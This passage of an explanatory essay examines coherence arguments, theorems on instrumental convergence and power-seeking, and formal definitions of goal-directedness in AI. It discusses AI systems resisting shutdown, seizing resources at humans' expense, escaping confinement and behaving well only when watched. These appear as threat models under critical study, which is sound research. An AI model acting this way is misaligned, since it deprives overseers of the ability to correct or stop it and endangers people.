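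He compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character loses points when injured and dies at zero. One could prove theorems about such games, such as that having more points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but it doesn't follow that we know what a person's health points are, and calling health "health points" makes it seem better understood than it is.

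The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the analogy to defend coherence arguments. Suppose somebody proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first was to give each of them a number of health points, with similar injuries removing similar numbers of points. He argued that this would be a major advance in medicine, even though the proof took the idea of an injury for granted. Ngo agreed that it would be useful if it helped doctors set priorities. But he would worry if they then tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept doesn't describe cells or metabolism. He thought people who use utilities to reason about the design of AI systems were making a similar mistake.

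Ngo's objection is strongest against the idea that a system will correct itself. We know that the couple in the second car are in conflict because we know what people are like and could ask them. We have no comparable way to divide a neural network into parts that want different things. But the objection has less force when the pressure to be coherent comes from the system's makers. The gym bot's owner can see the extra dollar leaving their account every week and replace the bot, whether or not it has preferences. In that case, what counts as waste depends on what the owner wants, and the argument depends on facts about what people choose to build.

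### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah replied to Grace that she was arguing against a view he didn't hold. He denied only that a superintelligent system must care about something. He thought it far from obvious that expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, care about anything, and questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, does.

Grace suggested distinguishing between having goals weakly and having them strongly. An agent that twitches because of flickering urges toward different outcomes has goals weakly, and the pressure for coherence could turn it into one that pursues some of those outcomes systematically. She had always taken coherence arguments to be about this change, so she had read Shah as denying that it happens. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense for this step. He had been attacking the previous step, from being intelligent to having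 any goals at all.

They also agreed that the pressure probably disappears for systems with no goals. Neither knew whether it becomes strong as soon as a system has slight goals, or only once the system is almost fully goal-directed. In a summary for AI Impacts two weeks after her essay, Grace wrote that the pressure toward coherence, and arguably toward goal-directedness, depends on "some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

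She thought the word "imply" in the title of Shah's post had added to the confusion. In mathematics it means that a conclusion must follow, but in ordinary speech it often means that something becomes more likely. She suggested "entail", which the title now uses.

Another commenter on Shah's post proposed that if only part of a system is goal-directed, that part will tend to eliminate the rest. Shah said this seemed right, but that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the system.

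### Where would the first goals come from?

In 2026, after the dispute came up again on Twitter, Yudkowsky commented under Shah's post that it seemed to completely miss how the argument works. His example was an agent that pays three cents to trade fruit in a circle. He argued that if developers train an AI system by grading later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will get worse grades. Evolution does something similar to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if their desires were ranked.

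An agent could in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky said training would eliminate such a preference. As evidence, he cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, the AI systems involved were coherent enough to hack their way out of confinement.

Which behaviour training removes depends on what developers grade. Suppose they train a delivery robot by checking only whether the parcel is on the desk at ten. A robot that first drives forty laps of the car park still gets full marks if it arrives in time. If the developers also subtract points for electricity, the laps lower its score, and training will tend to remove them. If they train a robot to dance, they may grade the exact sequence of its movements, and they may want it to go in circles.

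Another commenter answered Yudkowsky by dividing the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes matter to the agent, then a highly competent version of it will seek resources, continued operation and other generally useful means.

On this account, Shah meant that the argument needs both parts. An agent that wanted only to act at random from moment to moment would have no reason to gather resources, however competent it became. The commenter agreed that training could give an agent such a reason, especially now that developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a system when an automatic check finds its answer or result correct. But the commenter thought Yudkowsky's earlier writing showed that he had tended to assume the first part without arguing for it.

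The two sides therefore largely agree on the logic. Yudkowsky's 2026 comment relies on facts about training, which Shah had said such an argument would need. Shah's defender accepts that the resulting argument is valid, and even expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. Since no theorem guarantees this, the commenter sees room for research on building systems that also care about other things. Shah, too, expects goal-directed systems more than he did when he wrote his post. He now thinks it more likely that developers can reach human-level AI with deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, and he thinks this method would probably produce strongly goal-directed systems.

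They still disagree about what to call the argument. One participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always covered many arguments, including the one Yudkowsky had just given about training, and that critics kept narrowing the term to something easy to refute. The commenter who had divided the argument in two replied that the term had normally meant only the claim that agents which steer effectively toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers, which is a different kind of claim from a prediction about how companies will train AI.

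The same two people argued about a classroom in which students trade on a pretend stock market. The students want the prices to show numbers they find funny, such as 69 or 666, and don't care about ending up with a lot of fake money. The commenter therefore expected the market to be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The objector replied that students who traded this way would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave coherently, even if nobody had set out to be coherent.

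Suppose a prankster starts with $1,000 and keeps buying ten shares at $69 and selling them at $60. Each round loses $90, so after four rounds the prankster has $640, which is not enough to buy another ten shares. This removes the prankster from the market, but only because students need money to keep trading and somebody else is making the profitable trades. If every student trades for funny numbers instead of profit and the teacher restores their balances every morning, the easy profits will still be available at the end of term.

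## Do theorems about most utility functions close the gap?

Shah's twitching robot shows that some utility functions give a system no reason to resist shutdown or gather resources. Several authors accept this but argue that such functions are rare. If nearly all utility functions make resistance the best policy, a system that maximizes one of them will probably resist, even if nobody knows which one it is. To test this, they draw a utility function at random and work out what the best policy for it would do.

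Suppose a robot can press its own off switch or enter a hallway that leads to three rooms, and it stays wherever it ends up. Its four possible final states are being off and being in each of the three rooms. If the utility of each state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/4 chance of being the best. Staying on is optimal if the best state is a room, which has probability 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability would be 99%.

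We can get the same answer by assigning the utilities 9, 5, 3 and 1 to the four states in every possible order. Of the 24 assignments, 6 give the 9 to "off" and 18 to a room, so the robot usually does best to stay on, although we never assumed that it values survival.

### When more resources make a better outcome possible

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Resources such as energy make more actions available and never take any away.

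Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but can collect resources there without using up any it already has. If those resources let it reach a better outcome elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it loses there.

In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit from 0 to 1 uses one unit. Suppose the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its favourite region, which contains two 0s, and doesn't care about a second region, also of two bits. If it burns both bits in the second region, it can flip both 0s in its favourite region and get two 1s. If it leaves the second region alone, it has to burn one bit in its favourite region to flip the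 other, and gets only one 1.

If people live in the other region, they lose everything in it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources in space wouldn't protect the Earth from such an agent. It would leave the Earth alone only if it would lose more by taking the Earth's resources than it would gain.

The theorem requires that extra resources raise the highest utility the agent can reach. The twitching robot doesn't meet this condition because it already gets the highest possible score under Shah's function, and skipping a twitch to collect energy would lower that score. The model also lets utility depend only on final states, which excludes Shah's function.

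### A theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a more general version of the hallway result. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. They define its power in a state s as its average ability to do well from there, across many reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

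If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot's power when off is 1/2, the average of a single random reward. In the hallway its power is 3/4, because it can choose the best of three rooms and the highest of three such rewards averages 3/4.

Turner and colleagues' main theorem is about agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. For such an agent, only the states or loops in which it can remain forever matter, and we can call these endings. The theorem applies when one set of endings contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every ending in the smaller set into one in the larger, and when neither set shares a state with the remaining endings. If the rewards of any reward function are then reassigned to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the larger set as favour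 the smaller one. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most".

Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is one inescapable state and they could reach several other endings. In the paper's example, the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while escaping keeps thousands of endings available. This makes staying alive optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, although most of these functions look nothing like the real scoring system.

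The theorems hold only under certain conditions. A robot that cares only about the next step compares "off" with "hallway", and prefers "off" half the time. Even a patient agent doesn't always do best by seeking power. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to more power than its alternative (3/4 versus 2/3) but has only a one-in-three chance of being optimal, because it is usually a detour.

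Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that real systems rarely learn optimal policies and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the full state. Turner later extended the approach to decision procedures that aren't optimal, as long as changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. The extension doesn't establish which settings a developer will choose or a training process will produce.

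### Counting outcomes differently

Suppose the off switch only disconnects the robot's wheels. The controller still issues one more command, "go to A", "go to B" or "go to C", but the robot doesn't move. If utility depends on where the robot ends up, disconnecting leads to one outcome and staying connected leads to three. But if utility depends on the complete history, including the commands, each choice leads to three outcomes. The best of the six is equally likely to follow from either choice, so the robot has no tendency to stay connected.

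Turner himself pointed out that instrumental convergence disappears when utilities range over histories of actions and observations. In his setup, the agent chooses from the same number of actions at every step, even after its actions no longer have any effect, so every first action leads to equally many histories. Instrumental convergence returns if the histories record only what the agent observes, because a disconnected robot sees the same spot whatever it commands and so has fewer possible histories. It is also absent if a chatbot's utility depends only on the text it writes, since no event in the outside world gives it more texts to choose from.

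We can also reverse the tendency by adding outcomes to the shutdown side. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

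| What counts as a separate outcome | Outcomes after disconnecting | Outcomes after staying connected | Chance that staying connected is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's final location | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Everything the robot commanded and observed | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| The final state, with nine Dreamland states in place of shutdown | 9 | 3 | 1/4 |

Thorstad sees two possible responses. If most agents would enter Dreamland, developers could remove the threat by telling their systems about it. If most agents wouldn't, presumably because a sensible agent would value one kind of sheep-counting about as much as another, then the number of states doesn't determine what an agent prefers, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

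A natural reply is that nobody would give an AI system a random utility function over all possible histories. The goals people want a system to have are much more orderly and usually concern its effects on the world. This is a good reason to count final locations instead of commands, but it comes from what we know about developers, not from the theorem.

### Random desires in a detailed world

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes outcomes in fine detail and asks which tendencies remain. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Each possible world has the same expected value to her, values above and below that average are equally likely, and how much she values one world is independent of how much she values any other. The worlds include her own choices, so she may care about how she reaches a result.

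In a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Suppose the robot that stays on is assigned one of the three rooms at random. It then compares the utility of "off" with the average utility of the three rooms, and each is equally likely to be higher. The 3/4 in the original example came entirely from the robot's ability to choose a room later.

Gallow does find that Sia tends to prefer acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and each day she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If she is equally likely to want any of the ten most, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10.

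But this isn't a tendency to stay alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing gives her more possible later choices, so if her desires are random, she may well be more likely to play.

Gallow finds two other tendencies. Sia slightly favours acts that leave less to chance, because an act whose value is an average over many possible results is less likely to be either the best or the worst of several. In many simple decisions she also favours keeping her current desires, since her future self will then choose what she now wants. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the common claim that a rational agent tends to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources, develop technology or improve one's own intelligence,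 and concludes that the tendencies he does find at best weakly support the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to identify what is right in the claim about power after criticism from Gallow and from Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. He assumes an expected utility maximizer, though he doubts the arguments that any sufficiently optimized agent will be one. His "random agent" draws its utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions:

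- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function.
- No region of possible utility functions has zero probability, however unusual the functions in it are.
- The agent has zero probability of valuing every outcome equally, which excludes the constant function that fits every behaviour.

The agent then chooses between two positions, each of which gives it access to a set of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney calls a goal weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the position that better serves that goal as the other one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Whether power is convergent depends on how "more power" is defined.

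| Why position X gives more power than position Y | How likely the random agent is to choose X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others | More likely than Y |
| X extends the lotteries in Y in every direction | Certain |
| X offers a relabelled version of every lottery in Y, and others | At least as likely as Y |
| X extends a relabelled version of the lotteries in Y in every direction | More likely than Y |

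"Relabelled" means that the lotteries have the same probabilities but attach them to different outcomes. The first two rows can apply only if X and Y lead to some of the same outcomes. If outcomes are complete histories, two different choices never lead to the same outcome, so only the rows with relabelling can apply.

These results also cover choices in which the agent has something to lose. In the second row, for instance, the agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get X instead of Y. Survival and free information can fit these definitions too, since a living agent could often produce the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing, and an informed agent could ignore what it has learned.

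But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position X lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and gives the other three a 1/3 chance each. Position Y lets the agent raise the chance of an outcome it chooses to 1/2 and gives the other three a 1/6 chance each.

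| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants power to prevent the worst outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants it to bring about the best. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we have to know which kind is more common.

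The results predict more if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an expected utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI system with a good chance of gaining it would therefore be tempted, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. Tarsney thinks the results may predict little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

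### From most agents to one agent

An agent maximizes its own utility function, so its choices don't depend on how most rearrangements of that function would rank the options. Thorstad argues that rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have had one of them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's utility function, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but he is hardly any more likely to commit one.

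He expects something similar of a reasonably well-trained superintelligent system, because it would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, which gives us more information than a random draw would. But they thought it might be hard to find reward functions that don't create bad incentives to seek power. Both views are claims about how well training works, and counting rearrangements can't show which is right.

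Thorstad also separates the claim that power would be useful to an agent from the claims that the agent will pursue power and that it will do so far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they care at least somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

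This reply works only for agents that have such values. The agent in the bit example places no value on the other region, so it has no reason to hold back except what it would have to give up. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be more than enough to worry about. But he doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, and he leaves open whether an agent that seeks power will also try to take it from others.

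A claim about "most utility functions" therefore depends on a substantive premise about what an AI system could care about and how likely it is to care about each thing. If utility functions rank final locations, and every ranking is equally likely, most of them reward steering toward some place that the robot can reach only while it is on. If they rank sequences of commands instead, most of them reward an arbitrary sequence, much as Shah's function does.

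The premise may still be reasonable, but it has to match how people build the system. Suppose developers train a robot to deliver parcels. Nearly every goal it is likely to learn will require it to be on, so the chance that staying on serves its goal may be well above 3/4. If the developers also train it to value shutting down on request, and the training usually works, that chance may be well below 3/4.

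## Can goal-directedness be defined so that some systems lack it?

The prediction that advanced AI will be goal-directed is substantive only if some possible systems are not goal-directed. A good definition should exclude a robot that only twitches and include a strong chess program. A thermostat is a harder case because it keeps a room near a set temperature, but does so by following a very simple rule. Most proposed definitions build on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which explains a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett held that we are justified in doing this when it helps us predict what the system will do.

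### Is a goal the best way to predict the system?

Ronny Fernandez, whose reply condensed Shah's objection to two premises, proposed a definition that some systems don't meet. A system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to treat it as an expected utility maximizer. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. A robot that only twitches doesn't seem goal-directed under this definition, because you can predict it with a short program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and then chose whatever best served a utility function rewarding those twitches would be longer and no more accurate.

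Shah objected that the definition covers too much. Many people without technical training treat their laptops as having goals, and may have no better way to predict them, but that is no reason to worry that laptops will take over the world. Shah distinguished two reasons why a goal might be our best way to predict a system. We may know too little about the system to predict it any other way, in which case many of our predictions will be wrong. Or the goal may predict the system accurately even in new situations, which does tell us something about the system.

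Fernandez also offered a version that doesn't depend on what any particular person knows. A system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximizer. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. A mouse would probably count as goal-directed on this definition without being dangerous. One reply to Shah accepted this and suggested that the danger grows with how powerfully a system pursues its goal.

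Another reader pointed out a practical difficulty. To check whether a proposed AI system meets the definition, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare this with the behaviour of various utility maximizers. By then we could probably tell directly whether the system would deceive us.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device explanation is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent explanation is a utility function, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Each side pools the predictions of many candidate explanations in a weighted average, called a mixture. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives:

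P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour under the mixture of agents, and D is its probability under the mixture of devices.

In the most general version, a candidate that takes n bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves its weight. A utility function that merely lists the behaviour therefore gains no advantage. Suppose a robot makes 100 twitches, each left or right, following a list generated by coin tosses. A device explanation has to contain the list, which takes about 100 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those twitches has to contain the same list, plus perhaps 10 bits for the instruction to reward them. It predicts the twitches equally well, but it starts with only 1/1,024 of the device explanation's weight.

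Describing a system by its goal is useful when that description is shorter than a mechanical one. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By the same reasoning, a strong chess program would count as an agent. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

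Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The balloons were the only possible goals. A device could react only to its own last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the object's path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

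| Path | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning when one is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.85 gives odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The random path is a weaker case, because both mixtures did worse on it than giving each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 at every step, which would score 100 × ln 4 ≈ 138.6.

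Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which agents the observer considers. One path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device mixture scored 64.5 on it, where a lower score means a better fit. The agent mixture scored 30.3 if agents could change goals on the way, but 92.1 if they couldn't, in which case the path would have been classified as a device's.

The general version has a further problem if it ignores computing time. A device can then be a program that works out the best action for some goal, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing devices for the computing time they use. But agent explanations would have no such penalty for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty on utility functions. They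 accept that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's assumptions.

### A simple goal behind complicated behaviour

*Goals and short descriptions* proposes that goal-directed policies have short descriptions compared with a table that lists a random action for every observation. Most such tables can't be compressed. Shah thought a short description was a reasonable part of a definition but not enough, because a policy of always choosing "A" is extremely simple and has no goal.

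Kosoy's proposal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) looks instead for a gap between a simple goal and the complicated behaviour needed to achieve it. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The score of a policy π is:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

U is a utility function, and M determines the beliefs about the world paired with U. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and those beliefs. A policy scores highly if we can briefly describe a goal and some beliefs, but only long programs do as well as the policy by that standard.

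Suppose the twitching robot follows a list of 1,000 coin tosses. Shah's utility function for it and the shortest program that maximizes that function each take about 1,000 bits to describe, so their lengths differ by about 0 bits. When a reader pointed out that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function that is only slightly longer, Kosoy answered that a goal-directed policy needs a utility function much shorter than the policy.

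A policy's score can't be much higher than the length of its own shortest description, so "Always choose A" scores close to 0, and a thermostat scores low too. The problem is that perfect chess play would also score low, because a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game, although it would never finish in practice. An earlier version of Kosoy's proposal also counts the computing time and memory a policy needs. Every known method of playing perfect chess needs a great deal of these, while recognizing checkmate needs little.

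Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the proposal is a theoretical definition rather than a test. The theory behind it is also unfinished. Kosoy conjectures that randomly generated policies will rarely score highly. Kosoy also doubts that a rock has one natural utility function, but hopes that a policy with a very high score does. A first conjecture along these lines was false as stated.

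### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that researchers can calculate, at least for small problems. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares a prediction based on a goal with a blind guess. For a single choice among n actions, it is:

MEG = max over β of E[ln p(action)] − ln(1/n)

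Here p is the probability that the goal-based model assigns to an action, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The model makes p proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the model predicts random behaviour, and if β is very large, it predicts that the system will almost always take the best action. Choosing the β that predicts best allows for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. For a series of decisions, the measure adds up the results for each one.

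Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or right, and goes to it 90% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best β is ln 3, which makes the model predict a 90% chance of going to the cheese. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is (0.9 × ln 0.9) + (0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ −0.325. A blind guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

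| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.37 |

A mouse that goes away from the cheese 90% of the time gets the same score, because an aversion to cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, since halving β cancels the effect. If the mouse's choice has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, its score is 0.

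If nobody knows the utility function, the measure is the highest score that any function in some class achieves. With two outcomes, cheese or no cheese, the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues train a neural network to find a utility function that predicts the behaviour well. The search may miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the measure.

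The measure was tested in a small grid world with a cliff, gusts of wind and a goal region. An optimal policy scored 37.8 for goal-directedness toward the true reward when the goal was one square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When a neural network learned the utility function instead, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the true one. In another test, the agent acted at random some of the time. The score with a learned utility function was 26.1 when it did so 10% of the time and 0.09 when it did so 90% of the time.

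The measure avoids Shah's function by letting utility depend only on chosen variables, such as the cheese or the mouse's location, and not on actions. The twitching robot scores 0 for any variable that its twitches don't affect. If the variable is the action itself, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

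### Where the restrictions matter

The four definitions rule out the trivial reading in different ways.

| Definition | What gives it content | Robot with a random list of twitches | Thermostat | Strong chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez | A goal has to make prediction easier or shorter | Not goal-directed | Borderline | Goal-directed |
| Orseau and colleagues | Complexity lowers an explanation's weight, and the tests allow only four goals | Device | Borderline | Agent |
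| Kosoy | The goal has to be much simpler than the policy | About 0 | Low | High only if computing time counts |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Utility may depend only on chosen variables | 0 for variables it can't affect | The maximum for two options, if it always switches correctly | High, if winning predicts its moves well |

Leaving out the actions isn't always enough. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 for cheese but the full 0.69 for location, because a preference for being on the left predicts its behavior perfectly. We would learn more by blocking the way to the left, because a mouse that steers toward the left side would look for another route, while one that can only turn left would not.

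MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the situations the system normally meets, and suggest extending it to situations an experimenter has altered. Kenton and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system that adapts when its environment starts to work differently. An ordinary thermostat fails this test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But whether a system passes depends on which parts of a model count as the workings of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues show that the definition gives different answers for two diagrams of essentially the same mouse.

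High scores also need careful interpretation, because a simple system can reach a high total by making many decisions. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per decision. A chess program with 30 legal moves can score at most ln 30 ≈ 3.4 per move, or 136 over 40 moves. A thermostat that makes a decision every minute would reach that total in less than three and a half hours.

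A risk argument needs goals that concern the distant future, but researchers don't have to watch a system for years to find signs of them. If a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, its score on the measure for tomorrow is at least as high as its score for next week. A high score for tomorrow doesn't prove that a system has a long-term goal, though, since it can steer tomorrow's events without regard for next week.

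### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Each of these definitions requires a choice, such as how much weight to give computing time or which variables a goal may concern. Some critics conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proved that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal in some environment exactly when it involves no randomness. If any goal and environment are allowed, this criterion separates deterministic behaviour from random behaviour, so a robot that follows a fixed list of movements falls in the same category as a chess program. McGregor and colleagues question whether agents can be separated from non-agents in principle, as Orseau and colleagues try to do.

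Even random behavior can serve a goal if a system has no memory. In the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, a man must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives him a 1/4 chance of success, and no other rule without memory does as well.

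Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of the concept of an agent depends on a choice by the observer. A stick in a person's hand, for example, may or may not count as part of the agent. A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires another principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

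This is a good argument against expecting a definition without assumptions, but a weaker one against measurement. A train's speed also depends on what we measure it against, yet everyone who measures it against the track should get the same answer. Similarly, once we have chosen the cheese as the variable, anyone who does the calculation gets 0.37 for the mouse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies similarly that the measure makes the interpretation explicit, and adds that a high score shows only that some utility function predicts the behaviour well, not that this function is the agent's own.

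In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue against MacDermott and colleagues with variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every path is equally good and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. Both score 0, which is also the highest possible score in that grid. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that their measure describes the evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a mouse may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them. An experimenter could find out whether the mouse was searching for cheese by adding some. With an AI system, though, we may not know what to add, and a goal that the system currently has no means of advancing might not show in its behaviour.

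Another objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, described in more or less detail. The mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, protein, or food to eat later. Offering it cream cheese would rule out some of these, but there is always a more detailed description. This makes it hard to establish which goal a system has, but not hard to establish that some goal predicts its behaviour. The difference between two such goals can matter for safety. A delivery robot with the goal "deliver the parcels while somebody is watching" would behave just like one with the goal "deliver the parcels" until it was alone.

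Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to smell the cheese and watch the other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the causal diagrams behind the measure don't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. We could treat one mouse as part of the other's environment if its policy were fixed, but not if both keep adapting. This seriously limits the measure's use for AI systems that work in teams, although Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure goal-directedness doesn't show that it is absent.

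They are still open to using such measures as practical tools in suitable settings, provided researchers make their assumptions clear. For safety, they recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without first deciding what the goals are.

### Definitions that look inside the system

Behaviour alone can't distinguish Grace's two parked cars, so some researchers look for goals inside the system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) ties goal-directedness to the capacity to hold preferences about the environment. Having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its opposite, so a system needs a lasting internal state that records the choice. On this account, a classifier that learns probabilities from its observations has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has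 a preference.

This definition also has to restrict what the preferences are about. A thermostat seems to qualify because its dial setting is lasting and could have been different. But the same is true of the twitching robot's list. To exclude the robot, we have to require that the stored choice be about the environment and not just the robot's own movements.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe another approach, in which Xu and Rivera train a classifier on the internal activity of AI models. Some of the models learned from sparse feedback and others from dense feedback, and Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to find cheese may internally be tracking only something yellow.

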